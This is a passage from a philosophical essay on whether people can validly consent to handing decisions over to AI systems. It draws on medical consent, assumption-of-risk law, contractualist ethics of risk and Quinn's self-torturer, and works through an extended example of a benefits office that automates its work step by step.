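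In another story, more conscientious people set up a council to determine what the ants would want if they understood what people understand. After some controversy, the council decides that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about what ants would want here, since an ant that could comprehend the choice would have to be a different sort of creature.

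People consent to an act only under some description of it, and no description that an ant could follow would identify the farms or the voyages. If some endpoints of AI delegation are like this, nobody can consent to them specifically. Restricting the AI to actions that people can recognise might avoid the problem, but the equivalent rule badly harms Conitzer's ants. When a fungus strikes, their human servants are allowed to lead infected ants away from the colony but not to develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

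Conitzer limits his claim to AI whose abilities exceed ours roughly as ours exceed an ant's. He suspects that many alignment researchers have something more modest in mind. A system somewhat better than the best human experts might be able to explain its plans to people who worked hard to understand them. He also allows that people may keep extending their understanding through language and culture, but he sees no reason to be confident that it will reach everything important. He notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. These limits on understanding are not much of a worry for the benefits office, because any rules its system writes at the fourth step will be about who gets how much money, and residents will be able to read them.

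The comparison with ants also leaves out a difference that matters for consent, which is that a person can think about the limits of her own understanding. She can say that she knows the AI will do things she could never follow, and that she accepts this. "Whatever the AI decides" is a description of what she is accepting, but it tells her almost nothing. Whether she can consent under that description depends on how much understanding the first premise requires.

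### Valid consent without full information

Steinberg (2024), in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, thinks that the first premise demands too much. He starts from the terms and conditions that people accept when they use AI services. Some AI can change how it works, so when a user consents, neither she nor anyone else can know what she is agreeing to for the future. Steinberg calls this radical ignorance and grants that it rules out informed consent to certain kinds of AI. But radical ignorance also exists in other areas of life where people do seem able to give informed consent. He infers that institutions determine whether such ignorance undermines consent. He argues that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed, under conditions that protect a person's autonomy.

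Long-term psychotherapy is a good test case. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, quotes two writers who admit that neither therapist nor patient knows at the outset where therapy will lead, but who still think that patients can consent to it. The patient learns what therapy involves as it goes along and may stop, and her therapist has professional duties to her. A volunteer who takes the experimental drug has a similar protection, because a review committee must first approve the trial. These arrangements make it less dangerous for the patient or volunteer not to know what will happen, though they don't make the outcome foreseeable.

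The idea works well for an AI product that changes while everything around it stays the same. If a translation service changes its methods every month, its users can cancel, and a regulator can investigate complaints. A town could add similar protections to the first three steps of its delegation path, and would then have to decide what to tell residents about them.

On a longer path, though, the protective institution also changes. By the fifth step, the office meant to protect claimants consists largely of the AI system, and the staff who might have overruled it have left. Steinberg's approach could still work for the town if a body outside that path provided the protection, such as a court or an independent auditor with its own staff. A handover of a whole society would leave no such body outside it. Lawyers have a related worry about consent in general. Pozen and Levinson (2026) classify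 the legal strategies for strengthening consent or coping with its failure, and ask whether they are enough to protect vulnerable parties.

### Choices that change the person who makes them

The unknown discussed so far has been the AI. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul described decisions in which a person does not know what she herself will become.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. Even tasting a new fruit qualifies. An experience is personally transformative if it changes the person's core values or priorities. Paul is interested in decisions that involve both kinds of transformation. Her fanciful example is an offer to become a vampire. A vegan who loves sunbathing cannot imagine a vampire's life, and if she accepted the offer, she would come to find both veganism and sunbathing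 repugnant. Paul's more serious example is having a first child.

People usually make big decisions by picturing each outcome and asking how well it would suit them. Paul argues that this method fails for someone deciding whether to have a child, because she cannot properly picture the outcome and does not know which values she will hold when she judges it. Ordinary medical uncertainty is different. A patient choosing between two familiar drugs may not know whether she will get headaches or nausea, but she can say which she would mind more.

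Jacobs applies this to therapy with psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin, which is found in magic mushrooms. Patients often describe the experience as beyond words, and some have different priorities afterwards. In one study, psilocybin was given to people who smoked 18 cigarettes a day on average and had already tried to quit about seven times. Those who quit often said afterwards that quitting was one of the least important effects. In an early pooled analysis of several psilocybin studies, 18% of participants reported that their values had changed for the better and 5% that they had changed for the worse. For relationships with other people, the figures were 25% and 7%.

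According to Jacobs, informed consent in medicine serves two purposes. It stops doctors from doing things to people without permission, and it helps patients choose treatments that fit their values. He thinks patients can give permission for this therapy even though they cannot foresee its outcome. For comparison, someone might pay $20 to roll a die with an unknown number of sides, on the promise of an unspecified surprise if a one comes up. She would probably be unwise, but the decision would be her own. Medicine requires more understanding than a game does, and Jacobs thinks careful preparation, including conversations with former patients, can provide enough for permission. But preparation cannot enable a patient to judge whether the therapy fits her values, because the therapy may change those values. He concludes that informed consent in the full medical sense is impossible here, so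 it cannot be required. Doctors may still offer the therapy, but they should tell patients plainly how strange and serious it is, and perhaps call the patient's decision a commitment or a choice instead of informed consent.

Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, replies that many patients can meet even the more demanding standard. They cannot imagine a psychedelic session, but they know what their lives are like now. Someone with severe, treatment-resistant depression wants her outlook to change, and the therapy is supposed to work by changing it. Villiger takes part of his reasoning from the philosopher Rachel McKinnon's discussion of gender transition. A person who will almost certainly be unhappy as she is can reasonably choose a change she cannot imagine if it could hardly make things worse and might make them much better.

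She can also rely on other patients' results instead of her imagination. Villiger cites a pooled analysis in which 57% of patients responded to psychedelic therapy and 45% went into remission. At each of two research centres, only 0.9% of participants had negative symptoms after their sessions.

That last figure does not quite address Jacobs's worry, because it counts symptoms, and a patient could have none and still find that she no longer cares about her marriage. The 5% and 7% who reported worse values or relationships are more relevant. Those risks are small compared with the possible benefit to someone who is severely ill, so Villiger's conclusion probably holds for her. He does not extend it to everyone. The evidence comes from selected patients in closely supervised trials, and he doubts that most smokers suffer enough from smoking for the argument to apply to them. The argument also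 would not apply to another of Paul's examples, a blind saxophonist who values the life he has built around sound and touch and has to decide about surgery that might let him see.

A society considering handover looks more like the saxophonist than the depressed patient. Some of its members may be desperate, like the claimant with rent due on Friday, but many have lives they would be sorry to lose, and the change could make everyone's situation far worse. They also couldn't check how handover had gone elsewhere, because no society has gone through one. That kind of evidence could exist for the fourth step of the benefits office. If forty other towns had already let an AI system write their eligibility rules, residents could find out how claimants there had fared, although the first town would have had no earlier results to consult.

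According to *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, Fyfe and Lanphier's (2025) response to Villiger, he also defends the broader view that informed consent can remain valid even when nobody could remove the patient's ignorance and she cannot fully anticipate what the treatment will do to her. This is plausible if we think mainly about what the doctor discloses. A doctor who says honestly that nobody knows has kept nothing back, but it is less clear that the patient then knows enough to consent.

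*Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* (Taylor 2024) distinguishes autonomy from consent, which this debate tends to conflate. Taylor argues that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a decision any less a person's own, but that either can undermine the person's consent, because consenting takes more knowledge than deciding autonomously does. On his view, someone who autonomously chooses without knowing the outcome may not have consented to it.

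Taylor notes that Arnon Keren and Ori Lev take a different view, that false beliefs compromise autonomy but ignorance does not. A benefits office that writes "we do not know what rules the system will write" leaves the resident ignorant, while one that writes "your entitlement will not be affected" may give her a false belief. If Keren and Lev are right, only the second statement could make her decision less autonomous.

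### Knowing what one gives up

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what consent is for. If consent is meant to help people choose what fits their values, the impossibility argument is strong, because nobody can compare her values with an outcome she cannot picture. Villiger's reply to that argument depends on special circumstances that handover lacks. If consent is meant to authorise, people may need to understand much less. Both purposes matter in medicine, where a doctor must look after the patient but also leave her alone if she refuses. Political consent has more to do with authorisation, since voters permit a government to act for several years without knowing what it will face.

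Jacobs draws on the account of authorisation in Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill's *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). People normally have claims against one another, such as a claim not to be cut with a knife. A person who consents waives a particular claim, within limits and for a particular purpose. She therefore has to know what she is waiving, but not everything that will follow. A patient should know that a surgeon will open her abdomen to remove her appendix, but she need not know how her immune system will respond to the stitches. She should still be told about serious known risks, since otherwise she may misjudge what sort of thing she is allowing.

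On this account, the fourth step does not fail simply because nobody can list the future rules. Residents can know which claim they would be giving up, namely the claim to have elected councillors decide who qualifies for public money. They already accept rules that nobody has drafted whenever they elect a council. (Whether one resident can give up a claim that she shares with the whole town is a separate matter.)

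The waiver must have limits, though. Suppose the system could catch more fraud by reading claimants' medical records, so it writes a rule that makes payment conditional on access to them. A resident who gave up her claim to have councillors write the eligibility rules did not also give up her medical privacy. The office would need to tell residents which claims they were keeping, for example that a person will always hear their appeals and that nobody's payment will fall below a certain amount. With such limits, consent to the fourth step looks possible. In the original example the only limit is the council's budget, so residents would be giving up any claim the system later overrode, without being able to know in advance which ones.

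The waiver account can justify a version of the fifth step in which people outside the office are able to hold each successor to the present system's limits, but not the step as the town actually takes it. Patients often agree to an operation without knowing which surgeon will perform it. A resident could similarly agree that any successor the system chooses may do what the present system may do, and no more. But by the fifth step, the staff who could decide a claim by hand have gone. If the successor refuses her an appeal, nobody in the office can hear one, so her right to appeal does very little for her.

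Superintelligence creates a further difficulty because people can reserve only the claims they have thought of. Pistilli and Trevelin recount how Clearview AI collected billions of online photographs without asking anyone and built a face-recognition tool that police forces came to use. If a company had asked some years earlier for permission to copy publicly visible photographs, many people might have agreed without reserving a claim to walk down a street unidentified, because it would not have occurred to them that they needed one. If Conitzer is right, a superintelligence would keep finding such gaps in what people had reserved, and people might be unable to close them even afterwards.

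They could protect themselves better by reserving claims about results, since a rule that nobody may go hungry applies whatever method the AI uses. Another of Conitzer's stories shows a possible drawback of doing this strictly. People treat the ant hill as sacred and devote much of the galaxy to keeping it safe on Earth. The ants survive, but they can never live on other planets, even if they would like to, because that would mean changing the ant hill.

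### Approval after the change

Suppose the town goes ahead anyway, and twenty years later nearly all its residents are glad. They get their decisions in minutes and find it distasteful that an official once read through strangers' bank statements. One could argue that their approval makes up for whatever was missing from the original consent.

Later approval cannot supply the missing permission, because permission has to exist when the act takes place. If Mary Schloendorff had woken up grateful that the tumour was gone, she might have forgiven the surgeon, but he would still have operated on her after she had refused.

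Later approval might instead be evidence that the choice was a good one. If a student who complained about piano lessons is now glad of them, that gives us some reason to think they were worthwhile. But a transformative change may itself produce the approval. Jacobs remarks that we should not be greatly reassured to learn that no vampire regrets becoming one. He also quotes Saks and Golshan, who compare psychoanalysis with religious conversion. Someone may imagine that she can return to her old self if she dislikes the new one, but after the conversion she no longer wants to, and by then "it is too late to go back".

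This problem also applies to gradual change, which Villiger considers easier to consent to than a single psychedelic session because people can reconsider after each part. However, the person who reconsiders has already been through the earlier parts. In "AI 2040", voters have taken advice from AI forecasters for years by the time of the handover. If they then approve of the handover, we would want to know whether they would have approved of any other result just as readily.

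A changed person's judgement of the change can still be useful evidence. The 5% of psilocybin participants who said their values had changed for the worse show that people can criticise such a change after going through it. That makes the favourable reports from the other 18% more informative than the vampires' unanimous approval. Similarly, a town where some residents still complained about the AI system in the twentieth year would give us better evidence than one where nobody did.

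Our present values have no special guarantee either. Jacobs points out that some patients will be transformed whichever treatment they choose, or if they choose none. Twenty more years of an overworked office would change the town's residents too, perhaps by teaching them to expect little from it. They might then be proud of having kept their caseworkers, just as the residents of the automated town are pleased to be rid of theirs. Parents are often glad they had children, and people without children are often glad they didn't. If the people living in each future would approve of it, we cannot use their approval to choose between futures.

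The contented residents can still consent, for themselves, to keeping the system. They have lived with it for twenty years and know far more about it than anyone did in its first year. But their consent would require a real alternative, and after the fifth step the town has no caseworkers to go back to.

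## Is consent to a risk also consent to the outcome?

The residents who are glad of the AI system after twenty years are those for whom delegation went well. Others may have lost their homes after a wrong refusal, and if the office told them that they had accepted the risk, it would be confusing consent to a risk with consent to an outcome. A person who consents to a risk permits someone to expose them to a chance of harm, whereas consenting to an outcome means permitting or accepting the particular result that occurs.

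Suppose a surgeon tells a woman that 2 in 100 patients die during the heart operation she needs, even when it is done well. She agrees, and she dies during the operation. She permitted the surgeon to open her chest and expose her to a 2% chance of death, but she did not permit the death itself.

Suppose the surgeon had discovered halfway through the operation that she would certainly die unless he stopped. He would have had to stop, and he could not have justified carrying on by saying that she had "accepted" death. A patient who agrees to an amputation, by contrast, permits the loss of the leg itself, so her surgeon may go ahead knowing that she will lose it.

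If the surgeon made no such discovery and worked carefully, he did not wrong the woman who died, because he stayed within the permission she gave, even though she did not agree to die. Her consent would not protect him if he had been drunk or had known that the true risk was 20%.

### Assumption of risk in law

Courts have argued about this question since at least the 1840s, mostly in cases about workplaces, vehicles and sport. Lawyers call the doctrine assumption of risk, or *volenti non fit injuria* ("no wrong is done to one who consents"). The Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), an influential summary of American law, states the general rule that someone who voluntarily assumes a risk of harm from another person's negligent or reckless conduct cannot recover damages for that harm.

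Courts had applied the phrase "assumption of risk" to quite different situations. Someone might expressly release another person from the duty to take care. A baseball spectator might release the players tacitly by entering the park. A contractor might keep using a machine he knew to be dangerous after his employer had failed to repair it. Or someone might take a foolish chance, such as running into a burning building to save his hat, which a court could equally call careless.

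Under the Restatement, assumption of risk depends on what the injured person actually knew and understood, whereas carelessness depends on what a reasonable person would have known. In one of its examples, a man recklessly sets off fireworks in a public place. One bystander knows the danger and comes closer to enjoy the show. Another should notice the danger but doesn't. A rocket hits both, and only the second can recover damages.

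So a rule like this gives less to the bystander who knew more. An office that wrote frankly to residents about the system's errors would also be taking away their claims. Residents would have good reason to distrust such a letter, because reading it would leave them to bear the losses.

American courts once applied the doctrine harshly. *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* (Simons, 2002) describes a Massachusetts case from 1900 in which a worker complained about a dangerous rack of hatchets. His employer told him to use it or leave. He stayed, a hatchet fell on him, and he lost his case. The House of Lords had already recognised in 1891 that an employee who complains about an unsafe practice and keeps working has not truly agreed to the danger. *Volenti non fit injuria*, an online guide to the English cases, quotes the test as whether the employee agreed that "the risk was to be his". A claimant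 who complains about the office's mistakes and then files another claim because she needs the money is in much the same position as the worker.

Later American courts also required the injured person to have known about the specific risk that hurt him. Fifteen years after his opinion in Mary Schloendorff's case, Judge Cardozo rejected the claim of a man who had broken his kneecap on "The Flopper", a moving belt at Coney Island designed to make riders lose their balance. The man had watched other people tumble before he got on, and Cardozo remarked that "the timorous may stay at home". Simons thinks one can read the decision either as assumption of risk or as a finding that the park was not negligent. Either way, it depended on what riders could see. If the park had used inadequate padding without the man's knowledge, he would have accepted the risk of falling but not the risk of landing on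 that padding.

Because of this requirement, a town could hardly use the doctrine against residents at the fourth or fifth step, where nobody knows the specific risks. A signed waiver, however, can cover unknown risks. Simons notes that a member of a private health club may validly give up her right to sue over negligently created risks even if she doesn't know about the one that later injures her. But courts are less likely to enforce waivers that cover medical care, or that protect people who act recklessly or intentionally.

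### Why accepting a risk does not usually excuse negligence

In *Wooldridge v Sumner* (1963), a man knocked down by a galloping horse at a horse show lost his claim because the rider had not breached any duty to him. The court added that consent would have defeated the claim only if he had consented to the breach of duty, with full knowledge of the nature and extent of the risk. Consent to the risk of injury would not have been enough.

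*Nettleship v Weston* (1971) shows that someone can accept a risk without giving up the right to compensation. An experienced driver agreed to teach a friend's wife, but checked her insurance first. She drove into a lamp-post and injured him. The trial judge held that he had assumed the risk, since he knew that learners crash. The Court of Appeal disagreed because his insurance check showed that he meant to keep his right to claim. Lord Denning said that knowing about a risk and being willing to take it do not bar a claim unless the person also agrees to waive it. A commentary on *Nettleship v Weston* explains that the court still halved his damages because it found him partly at fault. A court can therefore reduce damages for a person's own carelessness without treating him as having agreed to be hurt.

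The rule matters most in medicine. Louisiana State University's law school gives the example of a patient who accepts the risk of brain damage from a general anaesthetic. The anaesthetist negligently gives her an overdose, fails to monitor her, and notices only after she has brain damage. She can still sue, even though she had accepted the risk of that harm. The law does not let patients assume the risk of negligent care, because they do not really choose to need care. Most states do let a skydiving company require its customers to waive their right to sue, since people can choose not to skydive.

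Physician's Weekly gives the further reason that a patient consents to treatment done well. The probability she accepts also assumes this. If 2 in 100 patients die when surgeons are careful and 10 in 100 die when they are careless, a careless surgeon exposes his patient to a greater risk than she agreed to. According to Healio's *Trends in negligence law* (2017), some American courts have worried that jurors who hear that a patient knew of a risk may think she waived her claim, however badly the surgeon operated.

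Housing benefit is more like surgery than skydiving, because people who claim it need it. A resident who knew that drafts contained errors accepted that risk on the understanding that a caseworker would read them. The office therefore can't use her knowledge to defend a wrong refusal that nobody checked.

English courts have occasionally relieved a defendant of all liability. In *Morris v Murray* (1990), a man went flying with a friend who had drunk the equivalent of seventeen whiskies. The plane crashed, the pilot died, and the passenger recovered nothing for his serious injuries. He never agreed to a crash, so a court may refuse compensation without finding that the injured person consented to the outcome.

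Simons would keep the defence only for two narrow groups. The first is people who prefer the dangerous option to a safe one that the other party could have provided, such as a passenger who urges the driver to speed. The second is people who insist on dealing with someone who could have turned them away, such as a stranded motorist who begs a drunk driver for a lift. A resident might belong to the first group if she turned down a checked decision next week because she wanted an unchecked one today. If she took the unchecked decision because the office offered nothing else, she only put up with the risk, and Simons does not think she should lose her claim for that.

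### Can exposing someone to a risk wrong them?

According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg held that if someone's sufficiently voluntary choice harms only herself, or risks doing so, that harm is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. This view is attractive because people differ so much in what they are willing to risk and for what. A mountaineer may reasonably accept odds that would horrify her neighbours, and officials who overruled her would be imposing their own view of a good life.

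Feinberg's principle is about what the state may forbid, though. It gives a town a reason not to punish residents for choosing the AI system, but does not settle what the town owes them if the system fails. It also protects only choices that are voluntary enough, and the choice of the claimant whose rent is due on Friday may not qualify.

Judith Jarvis Thomson paid more attention to the person who suffers the harm. *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (Zimmerman 2006) discusses an example in which she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson thinks that turning on the stove was permissible, and also that she ought not to have caused the death. Many people in her place would similarly not blame themselves for cooking but would still feel that the death concerned them. Zimmerman argues that the two judgements cannot both be true, and that since turning on the stove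 was permissible, it is false that she ought not to have caused the death.

On both Thomson's view and Zimmerman's, the neighbour did not agree to die. If Thomson is right, an office could introduce an AI system permissibly and still have done something it ought not to have done to a family the system made homeless. If Zimmerman is right, the family needs another basis for complaint, such as a promise of compensation.

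People may have a complaint about being exposed to a risk even before anything goes wrong. Martin Smith discusses a case in which one person endangers another but by luck causes no harm. Severe punishment might still be appropriate, which suggests that the victim has a right not to be exposed to risk at all. But almost everything people do, including turning on a stove, exposes somebody to some risk. If everyone had such a right, hardly anyone could act. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Consent solves part of the problem, because people can waive their rights, but a cook cannot get a waiver from every neighbor the stove might endanger.

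One alternative, allowing any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms, would let one group collect all the benefits while another suffers all the injuries. Some philosophers have therefore looked for a way to justify risks to each person separately.

### Prospects beforehand and losses afterwards

Their approach is contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed. It holds, roughly, that an action is right if one can justify it to each person it affects. Contractualists compare individual complaints rather than adding them up, so they would save one person from death even if this left any number of others with headaches. They disagree about how to compare complaints when nobody yet knows who will be harmed.

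Johann Frick judges a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes his main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save every child but permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of no protection, so about 1,000 children would die.

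Frick would use the second vaccine. Suppose that for one child, Ann, a life in full health is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine gives her an expected value of 8 and the second 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, one could say to each of them that "we did what was in your own best interest". Rüger, who rejects Frick's view, admits he finds this argument very seductive.

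Other contractualists judge a risk by the complaints of the people it will harm. Among a million children, some will almost certainly die, and a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. The fact that nobody could name her in advance doesn't seem to make her death less serious.

Rüger tests the two views with a villain who puts 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them made of weaker glass. He will either fire at the weak box, killing the hostage inside, or fire at the 25 strong ones, disfiguring those hostages and leaving them with lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected value of about 9.6 if the villain fires at the weak box and about 9.5 if he fires at the strong ones, so Frick's view favours letting one hostage die. Rüger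 sees no reason why it should matter whether the boxes are transparent.

But nobody in the example asks the hostages for their consent. If all 26 had asked for the single shot without knowing who stood where, the one who died would have a weaker objection. Frick's argument relies on people's interests rather than their agreement, so it can justify a gamble to people who never consented, but it can't establish consent.

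The view that favours the losers has a serious problem, which is that it could prohibit ordinary activities. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried, 2015) argues that principles which refuse to add up harms and benefits would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who gets no benefit from flying and loses his left arm when debris falls from a plane. Each person under the flight paths has a one in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, and ten million people live there, so we should expect about ten injuries. If one foreseeable severe injury were enough to veto an activity, nobody could fly.

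Endörfer's solution is compensation. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for Jeb's injury. Airlines could pay that sum to each person who is hit, or pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. The two schemes have the same expected value. If the airlines raised the advance payment to $1, people who cared only about expected value would prefer that scheme. On Frick's approach, it seems, Jeb would then have no further claim to compensation as he lay injured in his field, which Endörfer calls callous.

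Defenders of Frick's approach might answer that other people still have a duty to help Jeb. Endörfer replies that if that duty is only to drive him to hospital, he remains far worse off than he has to be. If the duty is to make up for the loss of his arm, those who side with the losers can permit air travel too, and Frick's approach is no longer less restrictive than theirs.

Endörfer thinks the objection holds even if Jeb chose the advance payment himself, which is harder to accept. An adult who understood the offer and took $10,000 instead of insurance has arguably given up his claim to the half million, though surely not his claim to an ambulance. Endörfer's objection is convincing for someone who made no such choice. Even a gamble that was reasonable beforehand can leave the loser with a claim to have the damage repaired, as it did for the driving instructor.

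### When nobody agrees on the odds

The surgeon and Frick both have a number for the risk. Many delegation paths have no agreed number, and even the word "risk" is ambiguous. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) distinguishes several technical meanings, including an unwanted event, its probability, and its statistical expectation value. An office that calls the risk small might mean that errors are rare, or that they are common but do little damage on average.

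Suppose a resident gains 10 if delegation goes well and loses 100 if it goes badly. If *p* is the probability that it goes badly, the expected value of delegating is 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*, or 10 − 110*p*. This is zero when *p* is 1 in 11, about 9%. At 1% the expected value is 8.9, and at 30% it is −23.

Now suppose that experts' estimates run from 1% to 30%. An office could make the gamble look excellent by disclosing only the lowest estimate, or terrible by disclosing only the highest. Averaging the two does not solve the problem. Their ordinary average is 15.5%, which gives an expected value of about −7, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 5.5%, which gives about +4. The office could truthfully say that it had averaged the lowest and highest estimates and still choose whether the expected value was positive or negative.

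Residents may also disagree about the size of the loss. For someone who would become homeless, it might be 1,000 instead of 100, and then even a 1% chance makes the gamble slightly unfavourable.

This weakens Frick's argument, which requires an option that is in each person's interest beforehand. If the experts can't agree whether the probability is above or below 9%, the office can't tell the loser that it did what was best for her. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk instead of the risk people estimate from their evidence. That might settle how strong the loser's complaint was, but it would not help an office that has to write to her before anyone knows the objective risk.

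### What consent can cover

The office could ask residents to accept a range for the risk. It would give the lowest and highest estimates, explain why the experts disagree, and say that the gamble is a bad one if the risk is above about 9%. Someone who agreed could not fairly complain later that the true risk had been near the top of the range, but she could complain if the office had knowingly left out a serious estimate of 50%. Giving a range is honest, but she must still decide whether to take a bet that the experts cannot assess.

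She could instead consent to a class of outcomes, such as late payments, wrong amounts and mistaken refusals, even if nobody knows how often each will happen. Her consent would not cover a system that used her claim to infer that she was ill and then told her employer.

The wording of the class matters, because "late payment" sounds much milder than "eviction". According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the philosopher John Oberdiek thinks that risks must be given their "gravest characterization". If that rule applied to everything, a bus ride would have to be described as a risk of death, and people would learn to ignore warnings. But the rule seems right for the claimant, since the possible loss of her home is what she would most want to know about a late payment.

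A cap on the worst loss is more useful than either. Suppose the office keeps paying her until a person has reviewed any refusal, which reduces her possible loss from 100 to 20. The expected value is then 10 − 30*p*.

| Probability of loss | Expected value, loss of 100 | Expected value, loss capped at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| 5.5% | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| 1 in 11 | 0 | 7.3 |
| 15.5% | −7.1 | 5.4 |
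| 30% | −23 | 1.0 |

With the cap, the gamble is favourable at every probability the experts propose, so the resident can now give well-informed consent even though nobody knows which probability is right.

Madeleine Hayenhjelm argues for a related limit in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*. She holds that it is wrong to impose a risk of a reparable harm that exceeds what anyone could realistically repair. She thinks decisions about risk must allow for uncertainty about evidence and morality as well as outcomes, and a limit of this kind has the advantage of depending less on exact odds.

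A cap is no use at the fifth step, when nobody is left to honour it. No cap is possible for a handover that might end in extinction or a permanent loss of control. Surgery can also end in irreparable loss, but the patient knows she may die, and she often faces serious danger without the operation. If people could consent to a handover on similar terms, they would have to accept the possible catastrophe described as plainly as possible, not just as a percentage.

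### What the loser may still complain of

Suppose the resident accepted the third step after the office told her the range of estimates, described the kinds of error, and promised to keep paying her until a person had reviewed any refusal. The system then refuses her claim by mistake.

Bad luck alone does not give her a complaint. If the office ran the system carefully and the mistake was of a kind it had described, it did what she had permitted. But she has a complaint if the office stopped checking samples, hid the higher estimates, or let her payments stop before the review. And unless she agreed to bear the cost of mistakes herself, she can ask the office to compensate her for what she lost.

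Her consent also gives the office no reason to leave the mistake uncorrected. Once staff know the system has misread her file, they are like the surgeon who discovers mid-operation that his patient will die unless he stops. If they do nothing, they are allowing an eviction they know to be unjustified, when she consented only to the risk of one.

A government that had warned its voters about the risks of a larger delegation would be in the same position when the harm began. It might be able to cite the warning to defend taking the risk, but not to defend carrying on after it saw the result. If it could no longer stop, voters could object that it had given up the ability to stop, unless they had knowingly accepted that too.

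## Does agreeing to each step amount to agreeing to where the steps lead?

A government or an office usually gives up, over several decisions, the ability to stop a delegation, and somebody approves each decision. Suppose the benefits office writes to the resident before each of five steps. Each letter describes the next change accurately, and she signs all five. When she later complains that nobody in the town can decide her claim by hand, the office shows her the letters and tells her she agreed to everything that happened.

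### What five signatures cover

O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, gives a reason to doubt this defence. Consent to an act under one description does not automatically carry over to other descriptions, even closely related ones. Philosophers call this opacity. Someone can agree to something without consenting to what it logically implies, what it causes, or its more specific details. On O'Neill's view, a patient who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has not consented to receiving the bad news.

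If consent never extended to the implications of what someone agreed to, people could disown too much. Someone who agrees to have all her teeth out can hardly complain that she never agreed to lose the front ones. So consent probably does extend to implications that anyone would see at once. But suppose the resident learns from the fifth letter that the system will choose its own successor and that the office will not replace caseworkers who retire. It follows that soon nobody will be able to decide a claim by hand, but she would need to know a lot about the office to work that out.

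Consent to each of two acts may also not amount to consent to both together. A patient may accept one drug from her heart specialist and another from her dentist without knowing that the combination causes bleeding. Companies write rules about combinations of acts for a similar reason. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the example of an employee who may draft payment instructions and approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment.

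The resident's letters have this problem. She accepted the third step because staff would hear appeals, but the fifth step removed the staff. If the fifth letter plainly stated that no person would be left to hear an appeal, her signature on it covers that, and her other four signatures add nothing. If it didn't, the other four can't count as consent to that, because none of those letters mentioned it either.

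### What sets the limits of each permission

Even a single signature can be hard to interpret. Suppose the second letter asks the resident to let the system decide "routine claims". She is thinking of yearly rent renewals. The office manager means any claim the system can process without help, including some disability reassessments, and neither notices the difference.

In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) considers three principles for settling such cases. Under the first, consent covers what the consenting person intended to permit. *The Permissive Intention Principle*, his chapter on this view, attributes its appeal to the idea that controlling whether you consent is worth little unless you also control what you consent to. On this view, the resident permitted automated decisions only on rent renewals. Under the second principle, consent covers what the person successfully communicated.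 This gives much the same answer here, because the manager never grasped what the resident had in mind.

Dougherty prefers a third view, that consent is behaviour expressing a person's will about how someone else may act, and that its scope depends on certain evidence about how to interpret that behaviour. If the letter gave rent renewals as its only example, the manager's wide reading looks indefensible. If a leaflet in the same envelope listed disability reassessments, the resident may have permitted more than she had in mind. This seems the most workable view for an office that deals with thousands of people and cannot ask what each was thinking. But the office writes the letters and leaflets, so it produces most of the evidence, and it would be fair to read anything unclear against it, as courts often read unclear contract terms against the party that drafted them.

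None of the three principles lets the office combine the permissions into a broader one. A resident who has signed four letters has shown that she accepted four changes, and perhaps that she is easy-going, but she has not expressed any wish about a fifth.

### The self-torturer

So far the resident's trouble has been that she did not know something. *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, a 1990 paper by the philosopher Warren Quinn, describes a case in which a person knows everything relevant and still ends up in a situation he would never have chosen.

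A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may leave the dial where it is or turn it up by one. Each time he turns it up he receives $10,000, and he may never turn it down.

In the first week he compares setting 1 with setting 0. They feel the same, and setting 1 comes with $10,000, so he turns the dial. In the second week he compares 2 with 1 and reasons the same way. The reasoning is just as good at 500 and at 999. After 1,000 weeks he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

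Nobody deceived or rushed him, and each week he could try any setting on the dial, including the last, before choosing. He agreed to setting 1,000 only in preference to 999, and nobody ever offered him a choice between 1,000 and 0. The resident's letters work the same way. Each offers her a choice between the current arrangement and the next one, and by the fourth letter neither option includes the caseworker who used to read her file.

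Philosophers disagree about where the man goes wrong. Quinn thought he should compare settings far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 100 and 200, and plan to stop at the one where the money best makes up for the pain. One more turn will still look attractive when he gets there, but he will have learned nothing new since he made the plan, so he will have no good reason to abandon it.

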